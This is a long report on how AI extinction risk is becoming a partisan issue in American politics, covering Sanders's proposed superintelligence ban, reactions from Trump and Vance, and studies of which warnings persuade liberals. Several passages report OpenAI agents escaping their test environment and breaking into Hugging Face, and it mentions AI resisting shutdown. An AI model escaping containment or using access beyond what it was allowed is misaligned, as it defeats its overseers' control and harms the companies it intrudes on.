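Sanders's office announced the bill five days before Coxon resigned, so it was not a response to the resignation, though Sanders unveiled it two weeks afterward. The announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cited the OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment in July. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

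Coxon's resignation brought the subject to far more people, partly because a senior colleague publicly agreed with him. International Business Times reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that its staff "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within a decade, though he said current models are not an extinction threat.

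#### Sanders's bill

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules. Developers would need federal approval before releasing an advanced model. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* adds that companies would need a federal charter and would have to open their systems and facilities to regulators. The bill would also forbid what Casar calls "AI building AI". People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty Sanders modelled on laws against unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

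The ban may cover more than its name suggests. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence to include systems that only "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, the ban could cover a product already on sale. Casar told reporters that nobody was coming to take away people's ChatGPT, but opponents could cite the summary to dispute that.

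*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. By introducing it, Sanders still made his position clear to progressives, who trust him more than most leaders. He also used language familiar to them, saying that humanity's future should not be in the hands of "Big Tech oligarchs". A left-wing voter who considers extinction far-fetched could back the bill just because they oppose giving Big Tech that much power.

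#### Trump's reply

On 14 September, before Sanders had published his bill, Trump posted attacks on the AI industry's warnings, particularly Amodei's. He asked when any industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* quotes him comparing the alarm about AI with the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. These comparisons cast the alarm as another attack on him by the same enemies, without addressing what AI can do. According to Stan's (2026) *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, he also likened the warnings to those about climate change, and both Vance and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, backed him.

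At the United Nations eight days later, Trump said of superintelligence that "we're going to encourage it, not rein it in". He had also ordered his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, because "artificial" made it sound fake. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* concludes that he didn't know the word had a specific meaning, which seems right. The speech is therefore weak evidence that he wants machines that outthink people. His use of the word may also make polls misleading, because a Trump voter asked about banning superintelligence could reasonably take that to mean banning AI.

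#### Vance and Frankenstein

Vance made his remark on the All-In Podcast, a business and technology show. He objected to AI developers who announce that they have built Frankenstein and then ask for "a one-world governance structure". NDTV's *Don't Build Frankenstein And Then Ask For Regulation* quotes his advice to them, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." If they couldn't stop, he wanted them to build defences. He complained that Anthropic's newest models could be used for hacking while companies desperate for defensive tools couldn't get them.

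Taken literally, Vance's call for companies to "stop" is closer to Sanders's position than to Trump's. But Vance wanted them to stop voluntarily and told them not to ask the government for regulation. This doesn't address the companies' claim that they can't stop because they are racing rivals. Vance also called Amodei's fear sincere and said it was "not about regulatory capture", though he had earlier been suspicious of companies that ask for rules. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, sees this half-sceptical tone as an act that other Republicans could copy as they look beyond Trump.

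#### The slogan

The phrase "Americanism, not effective altruism" appeared at about the same time. Some coverage credits it to Trump himself, but Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired effective altruism, describes a post on X from the Department of War in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*. The post showed the words over a picture of Trump saluting, with a promise that America would keep dominating AI. Singer at first took it for satire. He points out that the movement began with charity for the world's poorest people and that only part of it works on AI.

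Later in the month, a White House memo attacked the movement as catastrophist, globalist and cult-like, according to *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026). Until then, the religion comparison had come mainly from writers, investors and executives, but liberals can now also hear it from the Trump White House.

### How conservative media cover AI risk

Hostile conservative coverage often targets effective altruists personally. The New York Post called the movement a "wacky cult", and the Daily Caller called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel". Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) quotes both phrases and reports that the White House memo accused the movement of valuing "shrimp over families". Some effective altruists do work to reduce the suffering of farmed shrimp. That work has no bearing on whether an AI system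 will resist shutdown, but it makes the people warning about this look ridiculous.

Other pieces tie effective altruism to groups that conservatives already oppose. In December 2025, Erwin's *‘Effective Altruists’ Want China To Win The AI Race* compared effective altruists to hippies who wanted to disarm during the Cold War and accused them of repeating communist slogans. Dossier's newsletter article *What Is Effective Altruism* calls the movement a "secular cult" and says that its members overwhelmingly vote for Democrats, partly because of Singer's views on infanticide. It also calls many of the young people who join "largely apolitical", which makes that explanation doubtful. But a reader who believes the article would still associate fear of AI with Democrats.

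Some conservative coverage is hostile to both the alarmists and the AI companies. In a column for Blaze Media (2026), James Poulos mocks "doomers" for wanting to create an evil god so they can save the world from it. He praises Vance, but mainly for saying that people should not build such things. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claims that market forces make new laws unnecessary, but Poulos doubts this because markets don't always punish companies for selling bad products. A reader could come away from his column disliking effective altruists and wanting to stop superintelligence.

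In a leader reprinted by Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, The Economist complains that critics of effective altruism "find it easier to play the nerd than the ball". It credits effective altruists with predicting the rapid progress of AI but warns that their calculations lead to odd moral conclusions. The attacks haven't clearly weakened the movement. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP in November that people were now curious about it, and pointed to attendance at its October conference in New York.

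### Disagreement inside the parties

Republicans had been arguing about AI for at least a year before Trump's posts. At the National Conservatism conference in Washington in September 2025, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri argued that Americanism could not coexist with the transhumanist ambitions behind AI, and the psychologist Geoffrey Miller also attacked the industry. A year later the administration invoked "Americanism" to defend AI. Conservatives evidently have not settled whether their values are a reason to support AI or oppose it. Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, has opposed data centres, as Sanders has, and the two attended a conference on AI together in September 2026.

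Trump has also failed to win his own voters' support for data centres. The New Republic cites an August survey in which 75% of the public opposed building them in their communities, and says the opposition includes Republicans. Trump has called opponents of data centres "backwards and poor". People who live near a proposed site can form an opinion from their electricity bill or the noise, without relying on politicians. Few people have such experience of superintelligence, so party leaders probably have more influence over opinions about it.

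Several of the more modest proposals in Congress had sponsors from both parties. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI disclosed the July break-in. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and let the government intervene when a model posed a catastrophic risk.

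Democrats don't agree on how far to go in regulating AI. Sanders, an independent who sits with them in the Senate, wants a ban. In the weeks around his announcement, Governor Wes Moore of Maryland released a plan to regulate AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered faster implementation of a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. The Los Angeles Times describes potential presidential candidates rushing to show that they take the issue seriously. They are competing over how best to regulate AI, and a Democrat who told voters that the danger is a hoax would now stand out. Republicans disagree about whether there is a danger at all.

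Casar and Sanders wanted their bill to be a top priority if Democrats won back Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November. Those elections were a poor test of opinion on AI because few voters in Jain's poll ranked it as a top issue, so most people probably chose between candidates for other reasons. Primary elections are a better test of whether an issue has become partisan, because they can show whether a party's own voters punish a candidate for taking the wrong side.

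### Did voters follow their leaders?

The timing is more consistent with Trump influencing Republicans than with Sanders influencing liberals. In the polls discussed earlier, Republicans seemed less worried about the pace of AI in late September than in early summer, and Trump had spent part of September attacking people who wanted to slow it down. The two polls aren't fully comparable, though.

Liberals had become more worried well before the bill. The rise that Fox News found among them was already visible in December 2025, nine months before Sanders called for a ban. He may have strengthened their concern, but he also had good reason to expect a receptive audience. By the spring of 2026, before either man's September statements, Democrats were also much keener than Republicans on regulating AI.

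Politico's September poll came too early to settle the question. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) had summarised it by 17 September, three days after the "hoax" posts, so the poll could have captured little of the posts' effect. A pollster could learn more by re-interviewing the same people a few months later and comparing those who had heard Trump's or Sanders's view with those who had not.

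### What happened to environmentalism

Jeffrey Heninger studied the history of the environmental movement for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, looking for a warning. His study begins with *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*. In a 2023 Gallup survey of 24 issues, prioritizing the environment over energy development tied with government healthcare for the widest partisan gap. In Pew surveys about what should be a top priority for the president and Congress, the partisan gap was 47 points on the environment and 46 on climate change, about ten points wider than on any other issue.

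Heninger's comparisons with other countries cast doubt on the idea that caring for the environment is naturally left-wing because it requires government intervention. In a 2021 Pew survey of 17 rich economies, the gap between left and right over changing one's life to help the climate was almost twice as large in the United States as in any other country. Seven places, including Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, had no significant gap. South Korea and France have about as much general hostility between parties as the United States, so that hostility doesn't explain the difference either.

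The American gap is also fairly new. In the 1970s Democrats were about ten points more likely than Republicans to say the government spent too little on the environment. Support rose in both parties in the 1980s, and the gap had closed by the end of the decade. Republican support then fell sharply while Democratic support stayed roughly level. On similar Gallup questions, the gap grew from 15 points in 1997 to more than 50 in 2021. Republicans already favoured small government under Ronald Reagan, when their support for environmental spending was rising, so a preference for small government can't by itself explain the later fall.

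Heninger puts more weight on particular people's choices. Environmental groups allied with Democrats, while fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks worked with Republicans. If he is right, AI safety advocates have some control over whether their cause also becomes partisan.

#### Did taking sides help the cause?

Heninger's evidence suggests that environmentalists gained little from polarisation, though an advocate might accept it because journalists like a fight and a party can pass laws. In 1990 more than 70% of people in both parties wanted more environmental spending, and overall support fell as the parties diverged. Mentions of acid rain, deforestation and endangered species in books peaked in the early 1990s and then declined. "Climate change" is a partial exception, because mentions of it levelled off and started growing again in the mid-2000s.

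Congress passed most of its major environmental laws between the 1960s and the 1980s. The Senate unanimously ratified four environmental treaties in the 1970s and 1980s, but never ratified four others that the United States signed between 1989 and 2001. Presidents have since reversed one another on climate agreements. Bill Clinton's administration negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, and George W. Bush's administration refused to implement it. Barack Obama's administration negotiated the Paris Agreement, Donald Trump withdrew from it, and Joe Biden rejoined it.

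This pattern would be especially bad for a ban on superintelligence, because a ban protects people only while it is in force, and one hostile president could undo it. A wind farm, by contrast, keeps producing electricity after the government that subsidised it loses office.

#### Is AI a similar case?

This history can't establish whether environmentalists' closeness to the Democrats led to fewer environmental laws, because there is no comparison case. Congress may have passed fewer after 1990 partly because it had already passed the most important ones, although Heninger also counted major amendments to existing laws. Congress may also have become less productive on many other subjects. And environmentalists might have achieved even less if they had kept their distance from the Democrats while industry organised against them.

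One party can also pass a major law alone. Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the biggest climate spending law in American history, without any Republican votes. Three years later Republicans cut back much of it, in the same budget bill from which the Senate had removed the limit on state AI laws. An AI safety advocate could use this history to argue either for or against relying on one party.

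The industries also differ, since oil companies mostly shared an interest in resisting climate policy, while AI executives are divided. Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman have called for a slower pace, while Huang says no new laws are needed. Many conservatives dislike the technology companies for their own reasons, so a Republican can attack AI developers without offending her voters. These differences make AI risk less likely to become partisan the way environmental issues did, unless the companies that oppose regulation form a lasting alliance with one party.

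Environmentalists had decades to lose and recover Republican support, but someone who expects superintelligence within five years may prefer a law that one party can pass soon to a coalition that takes ten years to build. That argument depends on the party winning and staying in power, and on other countries, especially China, agreeing to similar limits. Sanders cites Reagan, a conservative who negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union.

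### An experiment on political stories about AI

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested how people respond when a politician talks about AI. After registering their plan, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024. They randomly assigned 3,304 people to a control group that read nothing and the rest to three groups of about 2,700 that read a statement by an invented politician.

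The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. A balanced statement called the future uncertain and promised both. Respondents had to answer questions about the text correctly before continuing. They then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition on Change.org.

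In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how many percentage points each statement added or removed.

| Outcome | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Gives job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign any petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | No significant change |

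The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention from 64% to about 71%. It did not make people any keener to sign a petition. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation, but that is too broad, since only the optimistic and balanced statements significantly reduced it. The pessimistic result leaves some room for doubt too. Treating the two groups as simple random samples, a difference in willingness to sign would need to be at least this large to rule out chance:

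1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 3,304 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 2,650) = 2.5 points

The pessimistic statement could therefore have had a small effect in either direction that the experiment missed.

The paper also reports less polarisation, measured by which petition people chose rather than by the gap between parties. In the control group, about 36% of people willing to sign a petition chose the balanced one. The balanced statement raised that share by about six points, and the optimistic one by about four. The statements tended to move people who had started with the opposite view. The researchers found no significant difference between how left-wing and right-wing respondents reacted.

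The effects on policy views didn't last. When the researchers resurveyed 2,991 of the respondents about two months later, those who had read a statement gave much the same answers as those who had not. Almost 43% of the full sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did.

Battiston and colleagues suggest that parties have little to gain from taking a strong position on AI, because extreme messages don't rally people and nobody knows who the long-term winners and losers will be. Sanders and Trump have since taken strong positions. Their experiment can't show whether that was a mistake, because the statements it tested were about jobs and the economy and never mentioned extinction. It also took place before any party signaled a position on AI in 2026.

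The study's use of an invented politician limits the comparison even more. People had no existing trust or dislike of him, and a politician's opinion becomes a cue because of those feelings. An experiment closer to current politics would give people the same warning about losing control of AI and attribute it at random to Sanders, to Hawley or to nobody. If liberals found it more convincing from Sanders and conservatives from Hawley, the choice of speaker would matter at least as much as the wording.

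## Which messages about AI risk work with liberal audiences?

Researchers have tested the content of AI warnings far more often than the choice of speaker. Only a few of their tests give separate results for liberals, and none of these is a large randomised experiment about extinction. Like the general public, liberals seem to prefer messages about jobs and children to messages about the end of humanity. But they also seem willing to take a warning of catastrophe seriously when it comes with evidence.

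### Ranking 18 messages

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* describes a MaxDiff test that the Seismic Foundation ran on 20 and 21 October 2025 with 1,063 Americans from five online panels. The foundation wants the public to press for AI regulation. Researchers wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

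Each person answered 15 questions, and each question displayed four messages picked at random. On average, a person saw each message this many times:

15 × 4 ÷ 18 = 3.3

Each message appeared about 3,540 times across the whole sample. If respondents picked a message about extinction as the most compelling 500 times and the least compelling 1,300 times (invented counts), its score would be (500 − 1,300) ÷ 3,540, or about −0.23.

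Each question produces one vote of each kind, so the 18 scores must average about zero, and some messages will score below zero even if respondents find all of them convincing. A low score for existential risk therefore means that people preferred the other messages, though they may still have believed the forecast.

Messages about jobs scored highest in the real test. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least from one message to another. Warnings about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Respondents more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest. In the detailed results, existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract says it came last in every group.

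One message about mental health, in which the speaker says AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real, scored so badly that it lowered the average for its whole theme. Without it, the theme would have averaged about zero. The study sampled many people but tested only three messages per theme, a small fraction of what an advocate could say, and a better sentence about extinction might have scored higher. The researchers did find that the choice of theme mattered more than the persuasive tactic.

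Warnings about weapons of mass destruction appealed mostly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, and this is the main difference by 2024 vote that the paper describes. It fits the polls in which Republicans supported national security measures such as export controls more strongly than Democrats did. The paper describes no similar appeal for warnings about existential risk among either candidate's voters. Those warnings did badly with nearly everyone, so a dislike peculiar to liberals can't be the main reason for that.

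Seismic's closest description of liberals comes from an earlier survey, in June 2025, of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States. Seismic sorted respondents into 20 groups by their answers to 15 questions. One group, World Guardians, leans socially progressive and is fairly affluent and somewhat older than average. Its members worry about climate change more than most people do and expect AI to make it worse. In this group, 57% worry about AI making decisions in warfare and 54% about it making decisions in politics, while 60% think AI is regulated too little, the highest share of any group. Seismic singled them out partly because they vote and sign petitions, so they are more politically active than liberals in general.

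Seismic wanted messages that would lead people to act, but a MaxDiff test records choices between messages rather than actions such as signatures or phone calls. In its focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Jobs, the most compelling theme, may therefore be a poor way to get people to contact their representatives.

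### Why extinction ranked low

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* gives three psychological explanations for why messages about extinction did poorly, but says it has no direct experimental evidence for any of them in the case of AI.

Messages about extinction may put people off by reminding them of their own death, but the test results don't fit this explanation well. According to terror management theory, such reminders make people cling to what they already believe, so the slogan "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" might catch their attention and then make them defensive. Yet messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also kill people in large numbers, did better than messages about extinction. Death evidently didn't put off participants in Seismic's focus groups either, since they repeatedly mentioned Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after using chatbots,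 when discussing harm to children.

People also underestimate exponential growth. Someone who sees AI improve modestly this year may not realise how far it could go if each generation of systems speeds up work on the next, so a takeover in a few years seems absurd. But AI would also have to improve a great deal to cause mass unemployment, and messages about jobs performed best.

The best explanation is that people engage more with information they can relate to themselves. Most adults have had a job, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. The explanation doesn't fit perfectly, since people without children ranked messages about children second. The paper uses the same idea to explain why the 1983 film *The Day After* changed opinions about nuclear war, another threat to humanity's survival. Its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities. If that is right,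 warnings about AI catastrophe should become more convincing once people know of a real event that resembles such a catastrophe.

A simpler explanation, which requires no psychological bias, is that respondents thought extinction was less likely than unemployment. That would be a good reason to find messages about extinction less compelling.

### Dial tests with liberals and conservatives

Such an event came to light in the summer of 2026, while the research firm Engagious was testing messages on groups of liberal men, liberal women, conservative men and conservative women. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of tests, held on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August.

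Engagious expected that a speaker would first have to acknowledge people's current worries about AI, such as its effect on jobs and harm to children, to earn the credibility to introduce catastrophic risks. The speaker would end by proposing six regulations, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for crises. To make catastrophe believable, the July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

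The liberals' reaction is surprising because many writers on the left treat such warnings as advertising. Perhaps an executive who calls his own product dangerous persuades even people who dislike him. The script also cited the three men together, so liberals may have believed one and distrusted the others.

Between the two rounds, the full extent of the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents became known. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the break-in. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that a danger people had regarded as conjecture in July now seemed real to them. So mentioning jobs and children in July had not been enough to make catastrophe plausible, at least to conservatives.

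Engagious also changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, so comparing them isn't a controlled experiment. The August script included an acknowledgement that the danger sounded like science fiction and Hollywood, and participants responded by naming films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. That acknowledgement may have helped persuade them. The incident probably made less difference to liberals than to conservatives, since liberals had already found the July warnings fairly convincing. Engagious didn't publish the group sizes or dial scores, so its comparisons are rough.

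| Part of the script | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei | Fairly convincing | Not convincing |
| "AI is dehumanizing" | Scored slightly higher | Scored slightly lower |
| Specific regulations | Receptive, though some doubted that they would work | Accepted them grudgingly, and disliked "more regulation" as a general idea |
| Other countries, especially China, getting advanced chips | Less concerned | More concerned |

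The claim about dehumanisation replaced a July claim that AI is making people dumber. The July claim failed because AI users didn't think it was true of them, though they did worry about AI's effect on children's education. The new claim scored much better overall. Its slight advantage among liberals supports Catherine Bracy's complaint that progressives talk about corporate power while people worry about what it means to be human.

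Some liberals in the August groups expected companies to flout the regulations or the government to enforce them incompetently. "Who's regulating the regulators?" one woman asked. This matches the polls in which Democrats were more supportive of regulating AI than Republicans but trusted the government less to do it well. Liberals with these doubts may already be frightened enough of AI, and more evidence of danger won't convince them that the regulations will be enforced.

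An experiment on 1,200 Americans also suggests that such doubts matter. Participants read articles about AI risk with different emotional appeals, then reported their emotions and opinions. Those who felt more fear tended to support a pause in AI development more, but believing that the rules would work seemed to matter even more for support for regulation. Roniger, who ran the experiment for a master's dissertation, called some of the analysis exploratory. She also noted that Republicans saw more risk but supported regulation less, a pattern closer to the polls of 2023 than to those of 2026.

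In July, Engagious's participants supported the six regulations whether or not they worried about future catastrophe, so persuading liberals that AI could kill everyone may add little to their support for a kill switch. Engagious also tested an optimistic script promising rapid gains in health, food production and the economy. Participants didn't believe many of its claims, though the AI industry might write a more convincing script.

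### What a short article can do

A survey experiment in May 2024 came closer to measuring persuasion. Researchers randomly assigned Americans to read a mock news article about AI's benefits, one about its risks, or only a short definition of AI. Both articles were a little over 400 words long and covered the same subjects, including jobs, health care, education and public safety. On education, for example, the benefits article promised lessons tailored to each student, while the risks article warned that students might stop learning to write. All participants then answered the same questions on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how the answers of each article's readers differed from those of people who read only the definition.

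| Outcome | Article on benefits | Article on risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No significant effect | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | No significant effect | +0.31 |

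The warning changed opinions more than the good news did. It reduced support for AI much more than it raised demand for regulation, so people can become warier of the technology without wanting the government to do much more about it. It also slightly reduced people's confidence that science solves more problems than it creates, which might bother liberals who campaign against distrust of scientists.

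The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. The analysis included 1,330 people in the control group but only 829 who read about benefits and 877 who read about risks. If removals account for some of that difference, the remaining readers were probably more patient than the control group, which could distort comparisons between them. Comparing the two articles largely avoids this problem because the same rule applied to both. Support for developing AI was 0.91 points lower among people who read about risks than among those who read about benefits.

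The main results combine people of all political views, so they can't show whether liberals' views changed more than conservatives'. The article also described mostly everyday risks, such as serious errors and surveillance. In an earlier experiment, some participants read a one-sentence warning that AI would disrupt lives and could end humanity. Of these, 55% supported AI's development, compared with 58% of those who read no message. One sentence may be too little to change many minds, whatever its subject.

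### An hour on extinction at Harvard

A much longer argument about extinction did change minds, though the audience had chosen to hear it. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

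About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change because people chose between seven ranges and the median moved up by only one. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 gave the same answer.

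| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers' views changed most, which makes sense if the arguments were new to them. The fall among experts comes from two people and could easily be due to chance.

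The study had no control group, and some people may have given higher answers after the talk because they knew what the speaker wanted. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If sceptics were more likely to skip the second, the average change is too high. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study, so he had a stake in the result.

The audience probably leaned liberal, as Cambridge, Massachusetts, does, but the survey didn't ask about politics. The audience wasn't typical even of Harvard, since 93% of the 89 people already agreed with the 2023 extinction statement before the talk, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. In a 2023 national poll, 70% of voters had agreed with it, so being young, educated and on a mostly liberal campus evidently didn't make people receptive to the statement.

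### Why a real case might persuade

The Harvard talk and the dial tests both gave people more than a bare warning, and other evidence suggests that detail matters. In an experiment described in the Effective Altruism Forum post *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia rated their concern before and after reading a story about AI risk. Every story raised concern, but stories with identifiable victims raised it more than stories with statistics, apparently because participants found the victim stories more vivid.

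The victim in Engagious's incident was a company and nobody died, so it isn't a pure example of this effect. It may have been more persuasive because it really happened. A vivid story can make an unlikely danger feel likely, but a true one is also evidence, so people have good reason to give it more weight.

A smaller pilot by Wilson is less helpful. It gave 100 Americans one of four short texts: a summary of experts' worries, an explanation of how AI might pursue its goals too literally, an analogy for superintelligence, or a story about a gradual loss of control. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned. The story did best, but the differences between the texts were small enough to be due to chance. A fifth of the participants were Wilson's friends and relatives. Participants also had to judge how much the text had changed their own views, which encourages them to say what the author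 hopes to hear.

### Do liberals respond differently?

In Britain, Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, ran the closest thing to a randomised version of Seismic's test. In March 2026 it randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026). In its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab had planned to record real actions, such as signing a petition, as well as intentions. Environmental harm scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

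The post gives no results by political ideology. The trial also supports a view the post's author already held, that campaigners should stop leading with extinction. The index seems to be relative, with the best theme set at 100. If so, a score of 14 doesn't mean that only 14% of people would act. Still, extinction came last in both a randomised British trial and an American ranking, so one badly chosen set of messages is less likely to explain the result.

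The environment ranked first, but Seismic left that theme out of its American test. American Democrats are much more likely than Republicans to expect AI to harm the environment, so a message about that harm would probably do better with liberals than with the country as a whole. The message's success would not be evidence that it was accurate. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who opposes most restrictions on AI development, complains in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* that campaigners test messages to find whatever will turn people against AI. He argues that the public already thinks data centres do far more environmental damage than they do.

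Messages about corporate power also appeal to liberals. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) combines survey experiments on more than 1,000 videos. Populist videos about AI increased support for the Democratic Party more than videos on other topics did. In one of the AI videos, the speaker warns that corporations will use AI to fire everyone and keep the profits, and promises a guaranteed job to anyone AI replaces. In the firm's polls, 88% of Harris voters and 41% of Trump voters said that things in America are rigged for the elite. On managing AI, 67% of Harris voters and 50% of Trump voters preferred helping displaced workers, even if that limited companies' profits, to encouraging innovation.

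These experiments measured support for a party, not belief in AI risk. A liberal could like a video and still think superintelligence is unrealistic. Committed Democrats also already support their party, so a video can't raise their support by much, and the results are probably more informative about undecided voters than about liberals.

A survey in 11 countries in spring 2024 suggests that ideology affects people's initial views on AI rules more than how they react to different scenarios. People on the left wanted stricter rules for AI at work than people on the right, according to Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026). But people across the political spectrum changed their answers when the scenario changed. Demand for strict rules was highest when AI destroyed jobs without bringing companies extra profit, and fell sharply when it also created new jobs.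 Battiston and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between left-wing and right-wing readers' reactions to their invented politician.

Experiments can easily miss such differences, though. Suppose researchers put 400 liberals and 400 conservatives in a group that reads a warning, and the same numbers in a group that reads nothing. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, the margin of error for the difference between the warning's effect on liberals and its effect on conservatives is:

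1.96 × √(4 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 400) = 9.8 points

An experiment on 1,600 people could fail to detect that a warning affected liberals more than conservatives, even if it raised liberals' concern by 12 points and conservatives' by four.

In early tests by AI safety groups, "superintelligent AI" worked better with Democrats and "dangerous AI" with Republicans, according to a summary in the newsletter Ben's Bites. The summary gives no numbers and relies on an account by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of those groups. If the result is real, it is weak evidence against the idea that liberals are put off by superintelligence because it sounds like a god. But Trump's use of "super intelligence" for AI in general may since have changed how Democrats respond to the term.

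### How extinction can rank last and still convince people

The results from Seismic and Engagious conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a liberal rates how compelling she finds four messages, out of ten. She gives jobs 9, children 8, inequality 7 and extinction 4. In a MaxDiff test, she picks jobs as the most compelling and extinction as the least. She then hears about the OpenAI agents, and her rating for extinction rises to 6.5. That is a large change, but extinction is still her lowest-rated message, so her MaxDiff answers stay the same.

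People can also accept a claim without finding it the most compelling message. Most Americans agreed with the 2023 extinction statement when Rethink Priorities asked about it, but many would presumably have picked a message about their job or their children if asked to choose.

The tests also gave people different amounts of time and evidence. Seismic's respondents compared short messages, four at a time. Engagious's participants listened to a whole script that began with familiar problems, and the Harvard audience chose to spend an hour on the subject. Extinction could seem a reasonable conclusion to someone who has just heard how AI agents broke out of a test, even if it is a poor opening line for a stranger with ten seconds to listen. Nobody has yet shown this in a single experiment. Researchers would need to vary the opening and the evidence independently, and recruit enough liberals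 to report their results separately.

The audience has changed since Seismic's test, too. Most people in the August focus groups had not heard of the break-in. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports on a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. In that poll, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for slower development and more oversight, and 55% thought a slowdown would be a good thing, while 13% thought it would be a bad one. Seismic ranked its messages nine months before the break-in, when advocates who warned about AI agents escaping human control had no comparable case to cite.

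## Should advocates fit the message to the audience?

Advocates who know which warnings liberals prefer still have to decide whether to give conservatives a different one. The main scientific argument for doing so comes from research on moral reframing, which means arguing for a position by appealing to values the audience already holds.

### Experiments on moral reframing

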